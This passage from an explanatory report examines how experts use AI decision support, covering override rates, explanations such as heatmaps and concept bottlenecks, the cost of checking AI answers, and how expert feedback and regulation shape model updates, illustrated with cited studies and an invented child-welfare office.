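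The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% came from repeated adjustments to the model and this formula's settings. The paper also reports override rates of 99.3% for diagnoses with 70–79% confidence and 1.7% for those with 90–99%. But confidence is part of the formula, so higher confidence automatically reduces overrides, and this result does not show how doctors respond to scores or whether the scores are calibrated.

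The formula can also accept a diagnosis that barely matches the record. For outputs with the highest rating for explanation, the weights are 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis of suitable length with full confidence and the lowest permitted similarity of 0.1 passes with a score of 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.73. An office or hospital using the formula on a new case would also not yet have the correct diagnosis to compare with. Yu and colleagues did not report how many of the accepted diagnoses were right, but they plan to compare their results with real physicians' overrides.

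Even with real clinicians, a lower override rate could mean better or worse decisions. The selective caseworker in the earlier example made 30 overrides, 20 of them right, which brought the total to 950 right decisions. If a new display halved her overrides, the total would rise to 955 if it prevented all ten mistaken overrides and five right ones, but fall to 935 if it prevented 15 right ones.

In Li and colleagues' first experiment, participants adopted the AI's advice more often when its displayed confidence was raised from 70% to 80%, but their accuracy improved less than with the correct score. In a hospital, more frequent adoption would show up as fewer overrides.

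## Justifications

A confidence score can show a caseworker that a flag is 67% likely to be right, but it doesn't point her to anything in the file that she can check. Designers add a justification, such as a quoted sentence or a coloured patch on an X-ray, to give users grounds for accepting or rejecting a flag. Practitioners ask for reasons more often than for scores, but experiments on justifications have often had disappointing results.

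### What experts want them for

The investigators who wanted a summary report and the GP who wanted to discuss the risks of two drugs with a patient had different uses in mind.

| What the expert wants to do | Forms that suit it | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Check this output | Source passages, or features that the expert can see for herself | The sentence in which a teacher reports a bruise |
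| Learn the tool's limits | Facts about training data and validation | The tool misses more cases when a file has no free text |
| Defend the decision to a supervisor or court | Evidence, with an accurate account of what raised the score | The teacher's sentence and the three earlier contacts |
| Explain the decision to the person affected | Plain written reasons, or a change that would have altered the outcome | A short letter that the family can answer |

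To check a flag, the caseworker needs evidence about the family. If the teacher's sentence is enough to show whether the flag is right, it hardly matters how the model reached its score. But if the score rose because of the family's postcode, the sentence would mislead a court that asks why the tool flagged them. The family could also correct a mistake in the stated reason and still be flagged.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. Faithfulness matters most for defending a decision, explaining it to others and learning where a tool goes wrong. Experts may ignore explanations partly because the form doesn't suit the purpose. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) concludes from earlier research that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant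 to the task.

### How software produces them

**Highlighted features** can be exact in a simple model that adds up weighted facts. Suppose the office's model starts at −2 and adds 0.5 for each earlier contact and 0.8 for a missed appointment. A file with three contacts and one missed appointment gets −2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, or a probability of 57%. The screen can show that the contacts added 1.5, the appointment added 0.8, and nothing else in the file affected the score.

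Larger models have no such list, so software has to estimate one. A common method, LIME, makes many copies of a text with some words removed, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It then highlights the words with the largest weights. The weighted sum only approximates how the model behaves on variations of that text, so the highlights can be wrong.

**Heatmaps** apply a similar idea to images. The software estimates how strongly each area affected the score and colours the most influential ones. A heatmap may show that a patch of lung affected the score without showing which feature of the patch was responsible.

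Software can find **similar cases** by comparing the model's internal numerical description of a file with those of past files and showing the closest matches. These matches did not produce the output unless the model itself decides by comparing cases. **Source passages** come from a search of the file or from a language model that copies out supporting text. Software can confirm that a quoted passage is in the file, but the passage may not have influenced the output.

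A *concept bottleneck model* makes the justification part of the calculation. One component detects concepts that people understand, such as a striped chest on a bird, and a second component calculates the answer from those concepts alone. The list of concepts therefore accurately shows what the second component based its answer on. However, the first component's reasons for detecting a striped chest are as obscure as in other neural networks.

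**Written reasons** from a language model may not show what drove its output, even when they are plausible or true. Reasons given after the answer cannot have produced it. Reasons given first can influence the answer, but they may leave out something else the model depended on. Developers can test a stated reason by removing the fact it cites from the file and running the model again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that fact.

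Fok and Weld point out that people also justify quick judgements afterwards with reasons that did not produce them. They argue that an unfaithful reason can still help with a single decision if the reader can check it. Such a reason can help the caseworker who verifies the teacher's report, but not a developer trying to find out why the model keeps flagging the wrong families.

### When people and AI are equally accurate

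In several early experiments, explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still, as it was with the fake hotel reviews in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or sentences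 for the reviews, and a short written argument for the test questions. About 100 people completed each version.

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with highlighted words | 88% |

In all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help them significantly more than the AI's confidence score did. Better explanations made no clear difference either, as participants did not score significantly higher with highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand than with highlights that software produced.

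These averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and test questions, an argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

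People wrote the arguments for the test questions, but the arguments are a useful stand-in for a language model's reasons. Explanations for the correct options came from a preparation book. One of the researchers shortened these and wrote equally concise, competent arguments for the wrong options. People who read an argument for a wrong answer chose the right option less often than those who saw only the answer and its confidence.

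The researchers also tried showing participants the justification for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

Clinicians might use explanations better than online workers do, because they know which parts of an X-ray matter. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps when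 a score was 50 or higher, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

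| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 64.0% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The standard model improved their accuracy, and heatmaps added less than two percentage points to that gain. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Clinicians who had recognised the bias could have ignored the model and returned to about 73%.

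Jabbour has said that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A clinician will find a highlighted collarbone suspicious only if they know that the colours mark what influenced the score. Even then, the highlighting does not settle the diagnosis, because an 80-year-old whose bones raised the score may still have pneumonia.

Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant, and some of it may reflect the extra look at the scan, because the heatmap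 always came last.

American regulation places considerable weight on clinicians' ability to review a recommendation. According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called on developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, provided that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them.

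The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so heatmaps would not have exempted the models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Still, the results suggest that showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation does not ensure they can assess it. A doctor can check a dosing rule against the guideline and a kidney test against the patient's record, but has no comparable reference for a coloured area on an X-ray.

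### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal and colleagues' study, argue that an explanation improves on the AI's answer only to the extent that it helps the person verify that answer. Their example is a maze. Without help, a person has to solve the maze to find out whether there is a way through. If the AI draws a path, the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall.

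When checking is that easy, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right on 10% of images and a person who is right on 80%. If explanations let her recognise all of the AI's correct answers, she accepts those and works out the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, slightly better than working alone.

The invented office can apply the same idea to time. Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to read a file and two minutes to check a quoted passage. Reading all 120 flagged files takes 40 hours. If the passages settle the 80 correct flags and she reads only the other 40 files in full, the total is 4 hours plus 13 hours and 20 minutes, or less than half. More generally, checking the justification first saves time if

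time to check it < share of cases it settles × time to do the full task.

Here the limit is two-thirds of 20 minutes, or about 13 minutes. A justification that takes longer to check, or rarely settles the case, adds work. When justifications are easier to check, more cases are also worth reviewing. In the earlier example, lowering the cost of an equally reliable review from 5 to 1 would raise the cut-off for review from 0.9 to 0.98.

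Many decisions do not allow such checks. A quoted passage can show that a file needs action but not that it needs none, so quotations are little help with the 20 cases that the tool missed. Fok and Weld make the same point about the maze, where a faulty path does not prove that there is no way out. Even a good explanation does not let anyone verify today whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

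Highlighted features can also mislead experts. They make a mistake look sound when the AI's reason for it is credible, and an expert who notices that the AI reached a correct answer for a bad reason may reject the answer.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three an answer without an explanation had produced the same advantage. But written reasons appear in both groups, and Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the comparisons, so they could easily have judged an explanation verifiable because it had worked.

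In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide a better test, because they registered most of their predictions in advance. Online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in mazes with 10 or 25 squares on each side. In a second experiment, other participants received the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". These directions were tedious to follow, and they reduced over-reliance no more than showing the suggestion alone.

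Making errors more obvious reduced over-reliance further. In one version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. People were also less likely to accept a wrong suggestion when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that over-reliance is not inevitable.

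This account fits Bansal and colleagues' results well, since even with highlighted words, people have to read a whole review to judge whether it is positive overall. It also fits the heatmaps, which did not settle the diagnosis. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because it has one correct answer and every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. In a real file, the passage that supports a wrong flag may look just like one that supports a correct flag.

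### Concepts that users can correct

Answers to many professional tasks are harder to check than a maze solution but easier than a medical prediction, because experts can check some of the facts behind an answer but not the answer itself. Concept bottleneck models suit such tasks in principle. For example, if a model that identifies birds overlooks a striped chest, the user can mark that feature as present and the model recalculates the species.

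*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 people. In one study, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, participants told two species of sparrow apart by visible features. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly.

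| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Showing concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with showing the answer alone in either study. With birds, however, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support.

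About a third of those who could change the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people, accuracy on birds rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. People who used the feature may have just been more careful. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails. But careful people may have had less to gain with emails, a familiar task, so the comparison does not rule out this explanation.

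Participants used the feature sensibly. For birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. For emails, where it is a matter of opinion whether a message creates time pressure, they changed 22% and 9%.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts work best when they are objective and the task is difficult, which agrees with the argument about the effort of checking. One result conflicts with this. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The study found no significant difference of this kind for birds, although their features were easier to check. The email result barely reached statistical significance, so another study might not replicate it.

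### Written reasons for professionals

Trials with language models provide more evidence about the effect of access to a model than about the effect of seeing its reasoning. In Everett and colleagues' trial, everyone who saw the system's diagnoses also saw its reasoning, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed. The earlier trial with an ordinary language model had the same limitation.

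A trial measuring the effect of the reasons would need to give some physicians only the diagnosis and others the diagnosis with reasons, and include wrong diagnoses with persuasive arguments. Bansal and colleagues' results on test questions suggest that such arguments could do harm. Quotations from the patient's record might work better if the model does not leave out passages that contradict them, because a physician can check them against the record.

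Studies of AI advice need to include some wrong advice, as an experiment on sore throats illustrates. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice and several kinds of explanation with a familiar clinical score. The 121 health-care providers predicted strep throat better with the AI, according to Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. But the advice was always correct, so agreeing with it could only help.

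Some of the providers' other choices suggest that the explanations had not fully convinced them. In negative cases, they requested a confirmatory test 30% of the time with the familiar score, 45% when the AI came with figures on its performance, and 51% when it came with the features behind its prediction. They also reported trusting both versions of the AI slightly less than the score. Providers may have wanted a throat swab because it checks the diagnosis directly, which the explanation did not do.

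### Facts about the tool as a whole

Performance figures like those in the sore-throat experiment describe the tool as a whole. Some of the doctors in Singapore and Thailand also wanted this kind of information. Developers often put such figures in a model card, a short document that describes the training data, known biases and intended use. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that experts depend more on general information about a tool than on explanations of single outputs, because they can often judge a case from the raw data. They cite only one study for this claim. They also found conflicting evidence on model cards, which reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others.

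General facts about a tool can help experts decide where to look, though they cannot settle an individual case. If validation shows that the office's tool misses more cases when a file has no free text, caseworkers can open the unflagged files without free text, which they would not find through justifications attached only to flags.

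## Feedback from experts and how the model learns from it

When caseworkers keep finding cases the tool missed in files without free text, that pattern could help improve the tool. But their corrections do not change the model automatically. Several people have to work on the corrections before they lead to a better version, and some corrections would make the model worse.

### From a correction to a new version

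Suppose the tool flags a family because of three earlier contacts, and the caseworker sees that two of them concern another family with the same surname. Her correction could go through six steps:

1. She rejects the flag and notes the mix-up.
2. The software stores her decision with the file, the score, the version of the model, and whether she saw the flag before or after reading the file.
3. A senior colleague confirms the correction, or settles the matter if two caseworkers have judged the same file differently.
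4. The developers decide what to change. Here they should repair the software that matches contacts to families, because retraining could teach the model to discount contacts that matter.
5. They test the new version on files that played no part in the change, and a manager approves its release.
6. Someone tells the caseworker what has changed.

The version matters because a model can change without anyone in the office deciding to change it. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) reports that an automatic file migration changed the weights of models in two arms of a running test. The researchers concluded that they should exclude any answer whose model version had changed or was unknown.

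For the fourth step, the same paper says developers should start with the easily reversible change that takes the least work, measure its effect, and make a bigger change only if that is not enough. For a language model, this means rewording the instructions before altering the weights. In the invented office, a manager can move the threshold back within minutes, whereas retraining can shift the score of every file. The process runs automatically until a new version is ready, but a person must approve anything that reaches users. The paper presents this as a plan to evaluate, so it is not yet known how much the process improves the tool.

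Developers can also act on corrections without retraining a language model. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about tables of clinical-trial results. When a clinician approves an answer, the software saves the question and its database query as an example for later. When a clinician corrects calculated values, the model tries to write a short program that reproduces them. If there are at least six different values, the software holds back 30% of them to catch programs that merely memorise the corrections. It then accepts a program only if it matches at least 90% of the values given to the model and at least 90% of those held back.

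Tests of such systems often use an answer key in place of an expert. In the experiment on trial tables, known answers to 299 questions replaced clinicians' corrections, and the researchers kept another 1,201 questions for testing. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) also simulated its experts. Retraining raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.52 to about 0.65 on new data. The invented office's tool would score 0.73. The score on older data also rose, from 0.64 to 0.69, even though a model can lose what it learned from old examples when it trains on new ones. These results depend on perfect corrections, but real experts make mistakes and leave many errors unreported.

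### Kinds of feedback

| Feedback | In the invented office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override log | The caseworker closes a flagged file | It does not show who was right |
| Corrected label | After a full check, she records that the file needed no action | It takes time |
| Reason for an override | "These contacts belong to another family" | Someone has to read and sort the comments |
| Edited explanation | She strikes out the postcode as a reason for the flag | The displayed reason may not be what drove the score |
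| New category | She asks for "housing problem only" | Developers need labelled examples of it |
| Label for a file the model chose | She judges a file about which the model is unsure | The model does not ask about its confident mistakes |

Override logs require no extra work from the expert, but they are hard to interpret. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, radiologists can accept, reject or send back the output of some AI tools. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that responses to a body-composition tool rose suddenly. The rise came from one new user, who was reviewing another tool's results and had responded to the body-composition results by mistake.

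Even a deliberate override can mean that either the tool or the expert was wrong. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes estimating each clinician's capability in each area of medicine. Overrides by highly capable clinicians would count as evidence against the recommendation, while overrides by less capable clinicians would suggest that those clinicians need support. The paper treats the problem as roughly solved for an area when both groups rarely override, but overrides would also be rare if everyone stopped checking the recommendations. It also proposes a dashboard showing supervisors where clinicians have gaps in capability, which could discourage justified overrides as well as mistaken ones.

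Experts' reasons help to separate these possibilities, so the criminal investigator who was willing to explain corrections was offering more useful feedback than a click. Corrections to the tool's explanations can also reveal errors that a label hides. As Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) explain in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, a flawed model sometimes gets the right answer by chance. If the tool is right to flag a family but does so because of their postcode, the label "correct" would reinforce the flaw. The caseworker can instead strike out the postcode. Developers could then add copies of the file with other postcodes and the same label, so that the model learns to ignore the postcode.

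In active learning, the model chooses which files the expert labels. Suppose caseworkers have time to label 50 extra files. A random 50 would include about five that need action, and the model might already be nearly certain about most of the others. The model can instead pick files whose predicted probability of needing action is close to 50%, because their labels usually give it more information.

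Borderline files may be as difficult for the caseworkers as for the model. Honeycutt and colleagues note that theoretical research on active learning assumes the person is always right. Selecting borderline files also misses a file that needs action but has a score of 3%, and it gives a distorted picture of the tool's accuracy. Caseworkers who choose files themselves can look where they suspect a weakness. An office would do well to combine files chosen by caseworkers, files chosen by the model and some random files.

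### Cases that nobody checks

If caseworkers review only the 120 flagged files, they find 80 that need action and 40 that do not. Every case known to need action was flagged, so the tool's recall appears to be 100% when it is really 80%. Researchers call these selective labels because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem with detained defendants in their bail study.

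Selective labels can also lead the office to make the wrong change. The log is full of complaints about false flags, so the developers raise the threshold. Suppose the tool then flags 90 files, 70 of them correctly.

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67% | 78% |
| Recall according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| Real recall | 80% | 70% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 30 |

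Managers would see fewer false flags and no sign of the ten additional misses.

Caseworkers could find missed cases by checking a random sample of unflagged files. With the old threshold, a tenth of these files (88) would include about two of the 20 missed cases. One month's sample is unreliable because it has a 12% chance of including none of them. If the numbers stayed the same for a year, caseworkers would find about 24 missed cases, and the office could then estimate that the tool misses between 12 and 28 a month.

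The developers can also train on the sampled files, but they have to give each one ten times the weight of a flagged file. Without the weights, 39% of the training files (82 of the 208 reviewed) would need action, and the model would learn that such cases are far more common than they are. With the weights, the share is about 10%, or 100 in 1,000.

A mammography tool in Moscow received both voluntary feedback and random checks. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, report that 33 radiologists clicked "agree" or "disagree" 8,406 times, while the tool processed 593,261 studies. The responses therefore covered at most 1.4% of the studies. The radiologists agreed with the tool 79.2% of the time, but they may have been more likely to respond when a result annoyed or impressed them. A separate expert reviewed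 a random sample of 20 studies a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022. These samples were small, but they could include cancers that the tool had missed, and they did not depend on radiologists choosing to respond.

### Labels and outcomes influenced by the tool

A file may have the wrong label even after an expert has reviewed it. If caseworkers accept ten of the 40 false flags because they trust the tool, the records list 90 flags as correct instead of 80. Precision then appears to be 75%, and the next version trains on ten labels that repeat the old version's mistakes. Collecting more labels in the same way would not solve this.

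In the Moscow project, the AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist read it second. During routine monitoring, the researchers treated the radiologist's conclusion as the truth, so if the AI misled a radiologist, they would have counted its error as correct. To avoid this, an office can ask caseworkers to judge some files before they see the tool's output, and keep those files for testing. It should also mix the random unflagged files with flagged ones, so that caseworkers cannot guess the tool's answer from how the files are grouped.

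Waiting for the real outcome avoids the expert's bias, but acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose the office helps the 80 families whom the tool rightly flagged, and this prevents harm in 60 cases. A year later, the records show harm in 20 of the 120 flagged files, or 17%. A model that learns from these outcomes would treat the 60 protected families as if they had never been at risk. It would then give similar families lower scores, and they might get no help.

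*Designing a Feedback-Driven Decision Support System for Dynamic Student Intervention* (2025) describes a system that adds students' records from after tutoring or counselling to the original training data and refits the model. The paper presents this as a way to capture the effect of successful help. But if a student passed because of a tutor, the refitted model may predict that similar students will pass without one. Developers can record what help each person received and try to predict what would happen without it, though this is difficult if almost everyone at high risk gets help. They can also train the model on an expert's judgement of whether action was needed, but then they have to keep the tool from influencing that judgement.

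### Disagreement and unpaid work

A correction is less certain when experts disagree. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, is hard to tell apart from similar conditions. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) cites only moderate agreement between experts, with a weighted kappa of about 0.48 to 0.65. If a model learns from whichever expert sends the most corrections, it may mainly learn that person's habits.

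A panel can settle some disagreements among experts, and later evidence such as a biopsy can settle others. Where neither is possible, developers can keep both labels, so that the model learns to give such cases a probability near 50%. Discarding disputed cases makes a test too easy. The Moscow test set included only mammograms on which two specialists agreed, but radiologists in routine work also have to read mammograms on which specialists would disagree.

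Reviewers also differ in how they rate the same tool. In Moscow, the monthly score from the expert review fell in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of reviewer in month 15. They had also installed a new version of the model that month, so the monthly scores alone cannot show which change was responsible. If the old and new reviewers had both rated the same batch of mammograms, the researchers could have measured how much their ratings differed.

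At 20 minutes a file, checking the random tenth would take the hypothetical office more than 29 hours a month, compared with 40 hours for the flagged files. Experts will probably rush their answers if managers add this work to a full caseload without allowing time for it. *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists*, which covers software that identifies implanted devices on chest X-rays, suggests offering incentives such as continuing medical education credits.

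At the Mayo Clinic, some corrections come from work that staff have to do anyway. Several of the AI tools draw outlines around organs or blood vessels, and imaging specialists correct these outlines before clinicians use them, for example to plan an operation. For three tools, the clinic keeps the corrected outlines to analyse errors and train future models.

### Does giving feedback lower trust?

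Honeycutt and colleagues tested in 2020 whether correcting a system changes how people see it. They showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes that an AI had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes by hand, with mistakes on 18 photographs. All participants said whether each result was right. One group also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds.

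The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Whether or not accuracy improved, participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only judged the results. Participants who saw accuracy rise rated the change more positively, so they did notice the improvement. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people remember errors better when they have to fix them. Correcting the boxes had a modest effect on trust, explaining about 5% of the variation in ratings.

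The same people corrected the boxes and expected the system to learn, so either the correcting or the expectation could have lowered their trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two in an experiment with 107 people and a system that was always 80% accurate. Telling participants that the system was updating made no significant difference to any measure. This was not a strong test, however, because the participants who were told this were only mildly convinced that the system used their feedback correctly, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 7.

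The negative effect of correcting boxes recurred only partly. Participants who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. They also estimated its accuracy as lower, but the difference was just short of statistical significance, and trust did not differ significantly. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The experiment was also not an independent replication, because the data for two of its four groups came from the 2020 study.

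Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. One group gave no feedback. A second group corrected the category and rated the five words that had contributed most to the program's choice. A third group could also change the list of words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

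Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference. Correcting a box around a face means repairing an obvious fault, because the face is either in the box or not. Which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list may feel more like shaping the program to one's own views. That would fit the finding that people were more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts. But the researchers acknowledge that the difference could also have arisen partly because the text program displayed its reasons and the face detector did not.

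These results may not apply to experts. None of the experiments recruited participants for professional expertise, and none of the systems learned from their feedback. Participants had to give feedback, and sessions lasted between 11 and 24 minutes on average. The researchers measured trust and perceived accuracy, but not whether people would rely on the system for a decision. Participants also could not see a recurring error disappear after an update, as a radiologist who uses a tool for months can.

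Experts may well remember the errors they correct, too. Reporting the same nipple shadow every day is similar to redrawing boxes around faces, while changing a tool's advice on a difficult treatment choice is closer to editing the list of words. A drop in trust could even help if experts trusted the tool too much before. The invented office could give caseworkers a more balanced picture by showing next to the correction form that 80 of last month's 120 flags were right. It should also tell them what it did with their corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and less when the leader ignored it.

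### Tools that changed in use

Hospitals have planned for years to use radiologists' corrections to improve AI tools. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes three stages. In the last stage, radiologists have tools to edit the AI's results so that developers can retrain it periodically. The Moscow project has unusually detailed figures on how a commercial product changed over several versions. The AUC in the table is the probability that the tool scores a random mammogram with signs of disease higher than a random one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

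| Version | Stage | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | Before clinical use | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15.0 | Before clinical use | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16.0 | Month 9 of monitoring | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17.0 | Month 15 of monitoring | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18.0 | Before entering the public insurance system | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

Expert feedback changed the tool. An expert tester objected to the coloured markings, which are hard to see on the monochrome screens radiologists use for mammograms, so the developer replaced them. At the radiologists' request, version 0.16.0 added the standard grading system for mammograms and a category for fibrocystic changes, which are benign.

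It is much less clear how far feedback improved accuracy. The rise from 0.73 to 0.81 came before routine use, so the radiologists' clicks cannot have caused it. For later versions, the developer added categories but also changed the model's architecture and expanded the training data. All the accuracy figures come from a test set of only 100 mammograms, and some of the researchers work for the developer. The study did not record whether radiologists found more cancers, but the share of imaging studies with technical defects, such as missing or incomplete analysis, fell from 9% to 1%.

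Across the Mayo Clinic's 17 tools, useful changes often did not alter the model. One tool outlines arteries in the head and neck for 3D images. When it failed, specialists had to start from nothing, which raised the median time for a case from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported many failures, but each one looked unique. Only the annual review of all the cases showed that the tool was failing on large images with thin slices, which often came from a new type of CT scanner. It had processed some of these images for over an hour before it failed, longer than a specialist would have needed to do the whole job by hand. The team changed the routing rules so that the tool no longer received those images, and started work on a new model.

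Mayo's staff can report errors through a ticket system, which notifies them once the problem is solved. In the yearly survey, users of a tool that combines different kinds of scan said it saved them a great deal of time and asked for it to work with more radioactive tracers. Error reports would have missed this request, which the clinic made a priority. Automated monitoring caught other faults. When the number of scans one tool processed fell to zero, Cook and colleagues discovered that someone had changed the description of the scans, so the software no longer recognised them.

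An improvement after a period of feedback does not prove that the feedback caused it. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that a tool's sensitivity for blood clots in the lungs rose from 84.6% to 90.9%, and suggests that the algorithm may have adapted to feedback. The two samples contained only 59 and 46 scans, including 13 and 6 that the software did not process, so a few patients could account for the rise.

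### Updating a regulated tool

Makers of medical software cannot simply let a product learn from every correction. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains that an algorithm that keeps changing could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, raising doubts about whether it is still safe and effective. The validation figures that some doctors in Singapore wanted would then apply to a version no longer in use.

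Significant changes to a medical device have traditionally required a new application to the FDA. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker and the FDA can agree on changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. Changes within the plan then need no new application, but other changes can still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A model that is periodically retrained on checked corrections and then put through a fixed test could fit into such a plan more easily than one that changes after each click.

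Fibresolve, a tool that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from CT scans, was updated in this way. The second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker, compared it with the authorised version on the same 300 patients. The plan required them to show that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than ten percentage points.

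| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

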